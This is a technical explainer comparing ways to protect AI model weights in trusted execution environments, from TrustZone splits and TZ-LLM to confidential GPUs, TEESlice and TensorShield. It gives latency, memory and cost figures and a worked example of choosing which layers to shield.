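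The server also does work for every user. In Cunningham's test, it spent 15.9 milliseconds computing per token. At 8.3 tokens per second, one user kept the server's A100 busy about 13% of the time, so the A100 could serve seven such users at once without batching. Renting it at $1.35 per hour would then cost about 19 cents per user per hour. Keeping fewer layers on the server would lower this cost.

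Batching tokens from several users makes better use of the GPU but does not shorten anyone's round trip. It can also let one user delay the others. When Xie and colleagues batched one user submitting a prompt with nine users generating text, a 32-token prompt slowed the batch by only 10%. Beyond 512 tokens, the delay grew almost in proportion to the prompt's length. Raising the load from four to nine requests per second increased the time between tokens by 44% with a plain split, but by only 5% with drafting and prompts sent in pieces.

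Memory also limits the number of users. For a 2,000-token conversation, the key-value cache of 28 Llama-like layers uses about 0.23 GB on the server. Cunningham's server deletes a user's cache after five minutes of inactivity to free memory. If the user then continues the conversation, the device must resend the activations for all the earlier text.

A split model also stops working when the connection fails, which removes one of the main reasons for running a model on a phone. The small drafting model could answer on its own during an outage, but its answers would be less accurate, and the device's owner could copy the model.

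## Running the whole model in protected hardware instead

Splitting a model is worthwhile only if it works better than running the whole model in protected hardware. Most of the fifty-fold slowdown that motivated early splits came from comparing a GPU with a CPU, so it largely disappears if the protected side has its own accelerator. The weights then stay inside protected memory, and activations no longer cross between worlds at every layer. This is difficult on a phone because the secure world has to take over the NPU and gigabytes of memory from the normal world, then return them afterwards. Newer servers already have protected processors and GPUs that can hold a whole language model, so the main question there is how much the protection slows inference.

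### Why secure memory is slow to obtain

Llama 3's 8 GB of weights would fill at least a third of most phones' memory, so reserving space for them permanently would hurt ordinary apps. When Wu, Chen and colleagues (*FlexServe*, 2026) tried this on a board with 16 GB, PostgreSQL's throughput fell by 43%, from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second.

The other option is to take the memory only when the model runs. TrustZone needs one unbroken block, which Linux can set aside at startup and lend to ordinary programs until then. An 8 GB block holds about two million pages. To get the block back, the kernel has to find a free page elsewhere for each page in use, copy the contents, update the owner's page table and release the old page.

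Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, found that a simple way of running the whole model in protected hardware adds 11.6 seconds before Llama 3 can produce its first token. Starting the inference software takes 2.3 seconds, clearing the memory takes up to 4.2, and decrypting the weights takes 0.9. The model file has to be encrypted because the normal world controls the storage. The remaining time, about 4.2 seconds, is roughly what reading 8 GB from flash storage should take at the board's 2 GB per second.

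### How TZ-LLM hides the delay

TZ-LLM prepares the weights of later layers while it computes the current one. This preparation includes clearing memory for the weights and decrypting them, and these tasks compete for the CPU with each other and with some of the model's own steps. TZ-LLM gives priority to any model step that is ready to run, and otherwise prepares the weights needed soonest. It also splits the preparation into small pieces so that a model step never waits long for the CPU.

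Loading the first layer still causes a delay because there is no earlier layer to compute in the meantime. TZ-LLM therefore keeps the weights of the early layers in secure memory after an answer, if the phone has room, and releases the last layers first. This order also keeps the protected memory in one contiguous block. Starting from a saved copy of the initialised software removes most of the startup time.

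The NPU needs a different solution because giving each world its own full driver would mean restarting a driver at every handover. A restart took 32 milliseconds on the test board, which is nearly all of the 33 milliseconds a camera app has to run a network on each frame at 30 frames per second.

TZ-LLM leaves the existing driver in the normal world, where it continues to manage power and the queue of jobs. A second driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world does only what a protected job requires:

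1. The secure world prepares a job and puts an empty placeholder in the normal driver's queue.
2. When the placeholder's turn comes, the normal driver hands over the NPU.
3. The secure driver blocks the normal world's access to the NPU's controls and waits for any earlier job to finish.
4. It gives the NPU access to secure memory and runs the real job.
5. It withdraws that access and returns the NPU, and the normal driver moves on to the next job.

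These handovers took 1.6 to 2.7% of the time to first token and 2.3 to 5.7% of decoding time. When another app used the NPU at the same time, protection slowed that app by at most 3.8% more than ordinary sharing did.

### What TZ-LLM achieves

The tests ran on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, a small NPU and 16 GB of memory. Wang and colleagues used four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, stored in one byte each, and filled much of the remaining memory to make clearing it slow. The result depends heavily on the comparison:

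| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model, loaded from flash with the same overlap | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model already in memory, short chat prompts | About 2.5–3.7 times as long | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model already in memory, longer prompts | 8.1–21.2% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Secure world without overlap or NPU | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |

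The first comparison isolates the overhead of protection, since a phone that is short of memory would also have to load an unprotected model from flash. Users who chat with the same model all day would notice the delay in the second comparison more, although caching some of the weights reduces it.

The averages also hide a larger slowdown at medium prompt lengths. Compared with the unprotected model loaded from flash, TZ-LLM took 2.5 to 22.3% longer to produce the first token with 32-token prompts, 22.2 to 55.3% longer with 128 tokens and 10.2 to 15.2% longer with 512. In both systems, reading from flash takes most of the time with short prompts, and computation takes most of it with long ones. With medium-length prompts, clearing memory and decrypting weights compete with the model for the CPU, and the overlap hides only part of that work.

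TZ-LLM slows decoding by less than 5% and exposes no weights to the normal world. Splitting added much more time, although the hardware differs in each case. In the earlier worked example, a split made each token take about a third longer. LoRO took 1.49 times as long as running without protection, and an attack later defeated its disguise.

TZ-LLM is less suited to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It loads all the weights because it cannot predict which of them a prompt will need.

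### FlexServe and protection by the page

FlexServe can protect scattered pages, so it does not have to find a single unbroken block of memory. On its test board, a NanoPC-T6 with 8 GB of memory already in use, FlexServe took 0.57 seconds to obtain another 8 GB, compared with 6.44 seconds for a single block and 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

FlexServe does this with Arm processors' support for virtual machines. Normally, the operating system's page table translates a program's addresses directly into physical ones. With virtualisation on, a second page table translates the result again, and only the hypervisor, a more privileged program, can change that table. FlexServe's small hypervisor removes the model's pages from the second table, so the normal world can no longer reach them, wherever they are in memory. The secure world can still read them and runs the model.

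FlexServe handles the NPU similarly. It reuses the normal world's driver but, during protected jobs, moves it into a sandbox that the operating system cannot access. A switch takes 0.21 milliseconds.

Wu and colleagues compared FlexServe with a TrustZone baseline similar to TZ-LLM, which used overlapped loading and the NPU but still needed an unbroken block of memory. FlexServe produced the first token 2.44 times as fast on average, or 1.85 times as fast when neither system had any weights cached. The second figure is close to the ratio between the two systems' slowest steps. For an 8-billion-weight model and a 128-token prompt, the baseline took 6.44 seconds to allocate memory and FlexServe took 3.27 seconds to read from storage, a ratio of 1.97.

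The advantage depends on how full the memory is. With no background load, the two systems took about the same time, but under heavier loads FlexServe was up to 3.05 times as fast. Both systems decoded at similar speeds because the weights were already in memory by then. FlexServe decoded 3% more slowly on average than an unprotected model.

Ordinary apps also benefit because FlexServe can return memory quickly. When the phone runs short, the operating system requests pages, and FlexServe releases model weights before the key-value cache, because it only has to erase the weights but must encrypt and save the cache. Returning 128 MB took 2.9 milliseconds. In tests that alternated between the model and common apps, the apps kept 97.2% of their usual performance. Memory allocation also disrupted apps less. Requests to a SQLite database took 1.46 times as long on average while the TrustZone baseline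 was clearing its block as they did under FlexServe.

### The disagreement over page tables

TZ-LLM and FlexServe come from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and share two authors, but they reach opposite conclusions about page-level protection. Wang and colleagues considered it and rejected it for three reasons.

Their main objection to a second page table is that it slows every ordinary app while it is on, because the processor has more tables to search whenever it looks up an address. They measured an average slowdown of 2.0% on the Geekbench tests and a worst case of 9.8%. Clearing a block of memory slowed the same tests by up to 6.7%, but only until the model had processed its prompt.

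They also argue that clearing memory need not add delay. With four threads, their board cleared 3.8 GB per second, nearly twice as fast as it could read the model from flash, so it can clear memory while the model loads. Finally, a page table restricts only the processor. Devices such as network chips can read memory directly, so the hypervisor has to control their access as well, which adds to the code that everyone must trust.

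Wu and colleagues found almost the same average slowdown, 2.46% on a different set of tests, but their system turns off the second table when the model has been idle for a while. Turning it back on takes about 3 milliseconds, including a check that nobody has altered the hypervisor. The hypervisor controls other devices by intercepting the rare changes to their memory settings.

Wang and colleagues had already pointed out that switching off the table would make any weights it still protects readable, so the system has to erase them first. A phone therefore cannot keep a model ready to answer immediately and also avoid overhead while idle.

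TZ-LLM's own speed results support the case for page tables. Its overhead peaked at 55% with medium prompts because clearing memory took CPU time that the model needed, and using four threads for the clearing would take more CPU time. However, TZ-LLM adds less trusted code. It adds about 100 lines to the secure world's operating system, along with the small driver, while FlexServe's hypervisor and its companion code total about 4,500 lines. Page tables look like the better choice for a phone with little free memory and many short requests. The two approaches perform similarly with long prompts or plenty of free memory.

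### A protected virtual machine

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) runs the network in a virtual machine in the normal world and doesn't use TrustZone's secure world for inference. A small hypervisor hides the virtual machine's memory from the main operating system and connects the NPU directly to the virtual machine. Because the virtual machine runs a stripped-down Linux, it can use the chip maker's closed-source NPU software unchanged.

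Handing over the NPU takes less than 0.04 milliseconds. The main system and the virtual machine each have their own driver, as in the arrangement that took 32 milliseconds to switch, but only the main system's driver controls the NPU's power and clock. The virtual machine's copy of the driver gets fake addresses for those controls, so the power and clock do not have to be set up again at each handover.

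Moon and colleagues compared ASGARD with a split on a board whose processor is closely related to TZ-LLM's. Running MobileNet in ASGARD's virtual machine took 2.01% longer than running it unprotected. A simulated version of ShadowNet, a split that disguises the linear layers and sends them to the NPU, took 4.33 times as long as ASGARD. It still took 1.43 times as long without the disguise, so applying and removing the disguise took about two-thirds of the split's time. The measurements exclude the delay of the message channel between the two sides, which the split would use more often than ASGARD.

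Crossings do not disappear completely. When the NPU meets an operation it cannot perform, it interrupts the CPU, and the main operating system has to pass the interrupt on to the virtual machine. ASGARD reorders the network so that several such operations run together:

| Network | Exits before and after grouping | Added time before grouping | Added time after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 → 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
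| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 → 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 → 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 → 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

The negative figure means the protected network ran slightly faster than the unprotected one, presumably because only the protected one used the new order. The Transformers slowed down the most before grouping because they make many exits in a run of only a few milliseconds.

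ASGARD's tests used small networks in a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory, so they provide little evidence about finding enough memory for an 8 GB language model. Wu and colleagues also object that a virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and slows other apps even while the model is idle.

All three designs assume the phone's hardware is trustworthy and do not protect against someone who reads the memory chips directly. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so the shielded part of a TrustZone split has the same weakness. However, a successful physical attack on any of the three designs would expose the whole model.

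### Whole language models on server processors

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran complete Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights in SGX enclaves and TDX virtual machines on recent Intel Xeon servers, and compared both with the same server without protection. As long as the model stayed on one processor, SGX lowered throughput by about 5 to 6% and TDX by about 5.5 to 11%. Overall, they put the throughput loss at under 10% and the added delay per token at under 20%.

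Part of TDX's overhead comes from using a virtual machine at all. An unprotected virtual machine was 2 to 5% slower than the bare server, and TDX added another 3 to 7%. Most of the rest comes from memory encryption, so the overhead falls when the processor does more arithmetic for each number it reads. Larger batches do this, and in the best case they reduced the overhead to about 2%.

These processors include matrix units called Advanced Matrix Extensions, which act as a small accelerator inside the protected chip. They make the model several times faster when it handles many requests at once, and they also reduce the relative overhead of protection.

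Overheads are higher for models that need two processors. TDX lost 12 to 24% of its performance, and SGX's overhead reached 230%, because the processors have to encrypt everything they send each other and the software for SGX and TDX does not keep data close to the processor that uses it. The 70-billion-weight model was too large for one processor's memory and took longer than 200 milliseconds per token, the limit Chrapek and colleagues use for comfortable reading.

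All these percentages compare a protected CPU with an unprotected CPU. A GPU is still much faster, by about fourteen times in SpliTEE's tests. But the CPU can be cheaper for light use. At cloud prices, a protected Nvidia H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX machine when handling few requests at once, and the costs evened out at a batch size of 128.

### Confidential GPUs

Chrapek and colleagues also ran the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on an H100 in confidential mode. This mode reduced throughput by 4 to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. The weights stay in the GPU's own memory, so little data crosses the encrypted path during inference.

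H100s are harder to protect when a model needs more than one. The direct links between the cards are unencrypted, so traffic has to go through the CPU. For GPUs in separate virtual machines, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without protection.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on a server with eight B200s, running a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. Protection reduced throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, because more GPUs exchange more encrypted data. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so using four saved hardware and reduced the overhead. With 1,024-token prompts, throughput fell by about 14% for 256-token answers but only a few percent for 2,048-token answers, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing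 the prompt.

The larger losses that Yin and Wang found on a B300 with standard software depended on the kind of work:

| Work | Effect of protection |
|---|---|
| Service with about one request per second | 1.1% less throughput |
| Ordinary language models, many requests at once | 13–14% less |
| Mixture-of-experts models, many requests at once | 25–28% less |
| Restoring a saved key-value cache before answering | First token takes 2.3 times as long |

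In tests, faster GPUs also lost a larger share of their performance in protected mode. With the same software and model, the loss was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300. The B300 computes faster, but its encrypted path to the CPU is no quicker. Splitting the model between secure and normal worlds would reduce performance more, because it uses that path far more often.

Confidential GPUs also have a cold-start delay. Loading a 120-billion-weight model took 287 seconds with the standard method. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by loading through eight GPU workspaces opened in advance. The difference matters for servers that start models on demand, since servers that rarely change models seldom have to load one.

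Protection for separate NPU cards is at an earlier stage. *SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues) estimates that existing designs spend about 40% of decoding time communicating with the CPU, which keeps the records needed to encrypt and check the NPU's memory. The paper's design moves those records onto the NPU. In simulation, protected inference ran 1.51 times as fast, with 1.63% more chip area and 6.6% more power. No chip with this design is on sale yet, so companies would have to wait for manufacturers to adopt it.

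### Where splitting still has a case

Splitting remains useful where a device's accelerator cannot run inside the protected environment. Many GPUs have no confidential mode, including Nvidia's A100, which data centres still use. The H100 has one but costs around $30,000, so a company that sells software for customers' existing machines can't expect those customers to buy it.

Phones and boards vary more. ASGARD requires an NPU that has its own memory-control unit, to limit what the NPU can read, and a reset that reliably clears everything left by the previous job. The Rockchip NPU has both. On Google's Pixel 6, a request to reset the accelerator must go through the secure world's operating system, which would slow each handover and add code to the hypervisor. Closed software is another obstacle. Wu and colleagues could not fit the chip maker's NPU software into FlexServe, so they built on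 a volunteer project that had reverse-engineered it.

These designs also need the device maker's help, since they change the kernel, the hypervisor or the secure world's operating system. A company that only publishes an app cannot make these changes, and it may not be able to use a TrustZone split either, because device makers usually decide which programs can run in the secure world. A split on the device therefore mainly suits a company that is allowed to install a small program in the secure world but does not control the NPU.

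Even then, a split has to be faster than running the whole model on the protected CPU, and its advantage differs between prompt processing and decoding. On TZ-LLM's board, the NPU saved over two minutes on a 512-token prompt compared with the CPU, so a split could be worthwhile even with slow crossings. For decoding, the NPU was at most 23% faster, so a split that added more than about a quarter to the NPU's time per token would be slower than using the CPU alone.

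## Choosing where to cut the network

A company that has to split its network still has to decide which layers run in the secure world. Shielding more of them usually slows inference and makes the model harder to copy, so the designer wants the fastest split that is still secure enough. Zhang and colleagues call this the "sweet spot" and define it as the solution to an optimisation problem:

**C\* = the configuration C with the lowest Cost(C), among those where |Risk(C) − Risk(everything shielded)| < Δ**

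A configuration is a list of what runs in the secure world. Its risk is how well an attack works against it, measured, for example, by the accuracy of a stolen copy. Shielding the whole network still leaves some risk, because an attacker can query the model and train a copy on its answers. The margin Δ is how much more risk than this the designer will accept. If copies of the fully shielded model reach 20% accuracy and Δ is one percentage point, copies made under the chosen configuration must stay below 21%.

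On a real device, the shielded part also has to fit in secure memory, and the total time has to meet any deadline.

Latency and memory use are much easier to measure than risk. A designer can time each layer once in each world and then estimate the time for any configuration by adding up the terms of the cost equation. Measuring risk means carrying out the attack, which involves training a copy of the model for each configuration. It therefore makes sense to calculate the times first, discard the configurations that are too slow or too large, and attack the rest from fastest to slowest until one passes.

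### A five-layer example

Suppose an image classifier has these five layers:

| Layer | Time in secure world | Time in normal world | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ms | 1 ms | 1 MB | 8 MB |
| 2 | 20 ms | 2 ms | 2 MB | 4 MB |
| 3 | 16 ms | 2 ms | 4 MB | 2 MB |
| 4 | 10 ms | 1 ms | 9 MB | 0.5 MB |
| 5 | 4 ms | 1 ms | 4 MB | A label |

The 1 MB photograph starts in the normal world, and the label has to end up there too. Copying data between the worlds takes 1 millisecond per megabyte, and each round trip between them adds 0.1 milliseconds. The whole network takes 7 milliseconds in the normal world and 63.1 milliseconds in the secure world, including copying the photograph in.

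Suppose, for simplicity, that security depends only on the share of the 20 MB of weights that the secure world holds. If the requirement is 40%, the best choice is to shield layer 4 alone. Layer 4 takes 10 milliseconds, the other four layers together take 6, copying layer 3's output in and layer 4's output back takes 2.5, and the round trip takes 0.1, for a total of 18.6 milliseconds.

The best choice changes with the requirements and the device:

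| Required share of weights | Device | Best layers to shield | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | As above | 5 | 10.6 ms |
| 40% | As above | 4 | 18.6 ms |
| 60% | As above | 4 and 5 | 21.1 ms |
| 80% | As above | 3, 4 and 5 | 37.1 ms |
| 100% | As above | All | 63.1 ms |
| 40% | Copying at 0.1 GB/s | 4 and 5 | 39.1 ms |
| 40% | Room for only 8 MB of weights | 3 and 5 | 30.7 ms |

When copying is ten times slower, returning layer 4's output to the normal world takes 5 milliseconds. Running layer 5 in the secure world as well takes only 3 milliseconds longer than running it outside, so shielding both layers is faster. If copying ran at less than about 23 MB per second, shielding the whole network would be fastest, because the photograph is smaller than layer 3's output.

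Memory has a more abrupt effect. If there is room for only 8 MB of weights, layer 4 is 1 MB too large to fit. Unless the program loads that layer in pieces, the only way to reach 40% is to shield layers 3 and 5, which adds 12 milliseconds because it takes two round trips and more copying.

A deadline can make the shielding requirement impossible to meet. At 30 images per second, the device has 33 milliseconds to process each image, which rules out every configuration that shields 80% of the weights. In that time, this device could shield at most 65% of them, by keeping layers 4 and 5 in the secure world.

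### Searching larger networks

If a design shields only the last layers, a five-layer network has six possible configurations, from shielding no layers to shielding all five. A computer can try every cut even in a network with hundreds of layers, as Neurosurgeon does when it divides a network between a device and a server. But if the designer can shield any combination of layers, five layers give 32 configurations and fifty give about 10¹⁵.

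Dynamic programming avoids trying them all. It works through the network one layer at a time and records the fastest way to finish each layer in each world. For the secure world, the rule is:

**fastest finish of layer i in the secure world = secure time of layer i + the smaller of:**

- the fastest finish of layer *i* − 1 in the secure world
- the fastest finish of layer *i* − 1 in the normal world, plus a crossing and the time to copy its output

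The same rule applies to the normal world, with the worlds exchanged. To ensure that a required share of the weights is shielded, the program keeps a separate record for each amount shielded so far. It can discard every slower route to the same point, because the time for the remaining layers depends only on where the data is. With fifty layers, two worlds and the weights counted in 200 steps, it needs about 20,000 records.

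Execution times and weight sizes can be added up across layers, but the results of an attack can't. Shielding one layer may give little protection while its neighbour is exposed, but a great deal once the neighbour is shielded too. Designers therefore have to test whole configurations, or find a score for each part of the network that predicts the test results.

### DarkneTZ and the last layer

Early designs chose the cut by a general rule. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi et al., 2020) shielded the last layers because earlier research had found that these reveal the most about the training data. The aim was to defend against membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training set.

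DarkneTZ measured the overhead of splitting networks on a HiKey 960, a phone-like development board, with 16 MB of secure memory. Running only the last layer in the secure world raised the CPU time for inference by about 3% for two small image classifiers and by less than 2% for six larger networks. Protecting that layer also made the membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a record was in the training data, no better than random guessing.

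DarkneTZ reports an overhead of up to 10% for training the network on the device when the shielded layers fill the secure memory. For inference, filling the memory raised processor time by up to ten times. Mo and colleagues attribute most of that increase to starting up the secure world, since each test ran the network only once. They found no added processor time for later inferences with the same model, so an app could do the start-up work in advance.

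The 3% figure also leaves out the main overhead of shielding on newer devices, where moving a layer into the secure world takes it off an accelerator. Both worlds ran on the same CPU when the figure was measured. In the five-layer example, the same setup would make the times in the two columns nearly equal, and almost any cut would appear to add little time.

Hiding the last layer also did little to stop people from copying the model. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, copies stolen from this configuration were nearly as accurate as copies stolen from an unprotected model. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* points out more generally that the right boundary depends on which security property the designer wants.

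### How much has to go inside

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much four of the five schemes they had attacked would have to shield to match full protection. They left out the fifth, ShadowNet, because it has no setting to change. For each of twelve combinations of network and dataset, they repeated the attacks at different settings and recorded the smallest setting that gave this level of protection.

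They expressed the result as a share of FLOPs, the number of multiplications and additions a network performs. A figure of 40% means that 40% of the network's arithmetic has to run in the TEE. The averages were:

| What the secure world holds | To prevent copying | To hide who was in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82% | 17% |
| First layers | 95% | 68% |
| Largest weights | 91% | 56% |
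| Randomly chosen layers | 95% | 42% |
| TEESlice's private branch | 5% | 5% |

The paper gives the range for the four older schemes as 42 to 95%, which leaves out the 17% for hiding training data with the last layers. For a company that mainly wants to stop others from copying its model, the relevant range is 82 to 95%. In 35 of the 48 copying tests, only shielding the whole network was enough. The settings tested were far apart, for example 90% of the weights and then all of them, so a finer search might have found slightly smaller amounts.

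The right cut is also hard to predict from the averages. With AlexNet's last layers shielded, preventing copying required running 100% of the FLOPs in the secure world on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, but 39% on STL-10 and UTKFace. Only the training data differed. A company therefore cannot assume that a cut that worked for one product will work for another, and would have to repeat the attack tests after retraining a model on new data.

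Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to cutting the network after training. The older schemes do this, but by then training has changed every layer, so private information is spread throughout the network. TEESlice separates the private weights before training, so only its slices learn from the private data. Each slice connects two nearby layers of the public network and is about eighteen times smaller than the layer it feeds into.

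The program then searches for the best configuration during training. Each slice has an importance score, which training adjusts along with the weights. If the network is accurate enough, the program removes the slices with the lowest scores and retrains the rest. It keeps the smallest version whose accuracy is within 1% of the original model's. The search requires no attack tests, because every private weight stays in the TEE whichever slices remain.

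Across the twelve combinations, the resulting networks had to run between 0.3% and 12.5% of their FLOPs in the TEE. However, a company with a finished model would have to train a new one in this form, whereas it could shield the old model's last layers without retraining.

### Why FLOPs are a poor measure of time

Zhang and colleagues counted FLOPs because timing every configuration on every kind of TEE would have been impractical. When they checked the measure on SGX, inference time rose steadily with the share of FLOPs in the enclave. This supports using FLOPs to rank settings of one scheme, but it does not show how much time a given reduction saves or whether two schemes with the same share are equally fast.

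TEESlice's results suggest that FLOP counts can greatly overstate the speedup from moving work out of the enclave. When TEESlice replaced ResNet18, 3.8 to 5.3% of the FLOPs stayed in the enclave. If time depended only on that share, TEESlice would have run about 19 to 26 times as fast as the whole network in the enclave. The measured speedup was roughly 6 to 8.5 times, partly because moving data between the enclave and the GPU takes time but adds no FLOPs. Secure paging also slows a network without adding FLOPs.

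A layer's FLOP count can be a poor guide to how much latency shielding it adds. Xiang, Wang and colleagues, in *AegisDNN*, timed each layer of several networks in an SGX enclave and on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Super. One fully connected layer of AlexNet, which needs over 200 MB of memory, ran more than 50 times slower in the enclave. Such a layer has few FLOPs for its size, so judging by FLOPs alone, one would expect shielding it to add little latency. Three small layers of PilotNet, a steering network for self-driving cars, ran faster in the enclave than on the GPU, because preparing and copying the data took more time than the GPU saved.

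The five-layer example has the same problem on the slow connection. If we counted only arithmetic, shielding layer 4 alone would always look better than shielding layers 4 and 5, even though it takes 2 milliseconds longer.

### TensorShield's choice for each tensor

Newer designs measure time directly and choose among smaller pieces of the network. Huang and colleagues describe a general shift from shielding large blocks to shielding only compact, critical parts of the model. TSQP, for example, keeps only a set of scaling factors in the secure world, and AegisGuard, by Wang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to pick adapters.

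*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses among individual tensors, which here means the table of weights in each linear layer. It scores each tensor by multiplying two numbers. The first measures how much the tensor's weights helped to reduce errors during training. The second measures how differently the private network and the public network it was built from focus on an image at that layer. A tensor that works much as it did in the public network gets a low score, because an attacker can download something similar.

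The program shields the tensors with the highest scores and tests whether a stolen copy is still more than one percentage point better than a copy of the fully shielded model. To save time, it predicts the result of each test from how quickly the copy learns at the start of training. This takes an average of 11 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for a full attack.

For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, shielding about 8% of the weights gave nearly the same protection as shielding all of them. Shielding the last four layers failed to protect the model, even though those layers contain more than 85% of the weights. The share of weights shielded is therefore a poor measure of security, although the worked example used it for convenience.

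The next step is to decide whether to process each critical tensor on the CPU in the secure world or, in disguised form, on the normal world's CPU or GPU. Sun and colleagues time every option on the actual device, including undoing the disguise and masking activations. They mask only the activations that would help a membership attack.

Their full equation adds the time for switching between worlds and a memory limit for each tensor. They considered this too hard to solve exactly and dropped the switching time, so each tensor gets the fastest option that fits. For a plain chain of layers, dynamic programming could have included the switching time. Omitting it probably mattered little here, since communication took only 2 to 6% of the time in their ResNet18 tests. Omitting it would be riskier for a language model, where crossings and small copies can account for most of the delay that splitting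 adds.

The tests used the same type of board as DarkneTZ, with secure memory expanded to 64 MB. Sun and colleagues compared TensorShield with Occlumency, which runs every layer in the secure world, and GroupCover, which disguises every linear layer and sends it to the GPU. The times for ResNet18 were:

| Image size | Occlumency | GroupCover | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s |
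| 128 × 128 | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s |
| 224 × 224 | 3.821 s | Out of memory | 0.863 s |

For the smallest images, GroupCover spent 0.497 seconds on computation alone, more than twice as long as Occlumency did on the CPU. A phone's GPU is much weaker than a desktop card and speeds up small layers very little. For these images, TensorShield therefore ran the critical tensors in the secure world, without masking. For the larger images, it masked the critical tensors and sent them to the GPU. Masking then took 36 to 42% of the total time, but TensorShield was still faster than either alternative.

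Across all the networks and image sets tested on this board, TensorShield was on average 5.9 times as fast as GroupCover and 4.3 times as fast as Occlumency, and at most 25 and 17 times as fast. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, tested without GPU acceleration, the averages were 1.7 and 2.1 times. Timing the options took 23 minutes on the HiKey board, and a company would only have to do it once for each type of device.

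The security of the chosen configuration is less certain than its speed. The search stops at the smallest set of tensors that withstands a particular attack, so it leaves little margin against a stronger one. TensorShield also relies on disguising any critical tensor it sends to the GPU, and it was tested before the 2026 attacks that defeated several lightweight disguises.

### Meeting deadlines with AegisDNN

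AegisDNN applies the same kind of optimisation to a different threat. It protects networks in systems such as self-driving cars from an attacker who changes bits in memory to cause wrong answers. It aims to keep the risk, meaning the chance that such a change alters the network's answer, below a set limit while using as little processor time as possible.

Xiang and colleagues used the longest time they observed for each layer, since an average would hide the runs that miss a deadline. Measuring the risk was much slower. Their version of AlexNet has 22 layers, which gives about 4 million configurations, and they estimated that testing them all would take 33 years. Instead, they tested 1,024, which took about three days, and fitted a formula to predict the rest. For the four networks they tried, the predictions were off by 1 to 5% on average.

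The layer profiles show why time and risk have to be considered together. Changing the weights of AlexNet's layer 19 altered the answer 39% of the time, and running that layer in the enclave took 262 milliseconds. Changing layer 17's weights altered the answer only 9% of the time, and running it in the enclave took 1,184 milliseconds. Protecting layer 19 therefore addresses a greater risk in less than a quarter of the time.

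Protecting neighbouring layers as a group also reduces overhead. The activations that pass between them stay in the enclave, which avoids two copy operations and keeps the data out of an attacker's reach. AegisDNN's dynamic programming algorithm therefore counts copying only at the ends of each protected group, and the designer can limit the number of groups. In a test with two networks, the algorithm found a configuration in 80 milliseconds, while an exhaustive search took 508 seconds. Both configurations produced a correct answer on time in 97% of runs.

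In the main tests, several networks shared one machine, with deadlines between 30 and 500 milliseconds. AegisDNN missed at most 1.7% of deadlines, while running everything in the enclave missed at least 96.5%. A simpler version that protected the most vulnerable layers without regard to time missed about 97% of deadlines under the heavier attacks.

These results depend on letting only one network use the enclave at a time. When Xiang and colleagues had two programs share it, a program that needed 30 MB ran up to 120 times slower while the other cycled through 200 MB. Layers can therefore take far longer on a busy machine than on an idle one. Later runs could also exceed the longest time observed. For a configuration to pass a formal test for never missing a deadline, Xiang and colleagues had to lengthen three of the seven deadlines in one set of tasks, including one from 50 to 100 milliseconds.

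### Dividing memory on a microcontroller

On a microcontroller, it can be better to leave the network whole and divide the memory. *IP Protection in TinyML*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, presents STML, which runs the entire model in the secure world. This fixes the level of security, so the only remaining problem is to find the fastest way to share the chip's memory between the model and the programs in the normal world.

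Their test chip had 256 KB of working memory and 512 KB of internal flash storage, with an SD card for anything that did not fit. When an urgent task in the normal world interrupts the model, the system may have to encrypt part of the model's data and move it to the card, then bring it back afterwards. STML therefore minimises:

**total delay = world switches and swapping + inference + encryption and decryption + loading from the card**

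It decides separately which layers to keep in internal flash, using dynamic programming to fill the available space as fully as possible. It also has to choose how much working memory each world gets at every switch. There are too many combinations to try, so it uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best divisions found so far. It can shrink the model too, as long as accuracy stays above a limit the developer sets.

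Protection added only 0.0026% to inference time for seven small models when the whole model fitted in secure memory. When each world had a fixed half of the memory, larger models ran about 15% slower on average because of swapping and encryption. The paper reports that optimisation reduced the overhead by 40% on average.

Part of that gain came from shrinking the models, which reduced inference time by about 30% and would have sped up an unprotected model as well. The most effective step was loading the next layer from the card while the processor worked on the current one. Without it, inference took 1.5 times as long.

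STML's plan also assumes that the designer knows in advance when the other tasks will run. That is realistic for a sensor that takes readings at fixed intervals. On a phone, where the user can open any app at any moment, the system would have to divide the memory again as conditions changed.
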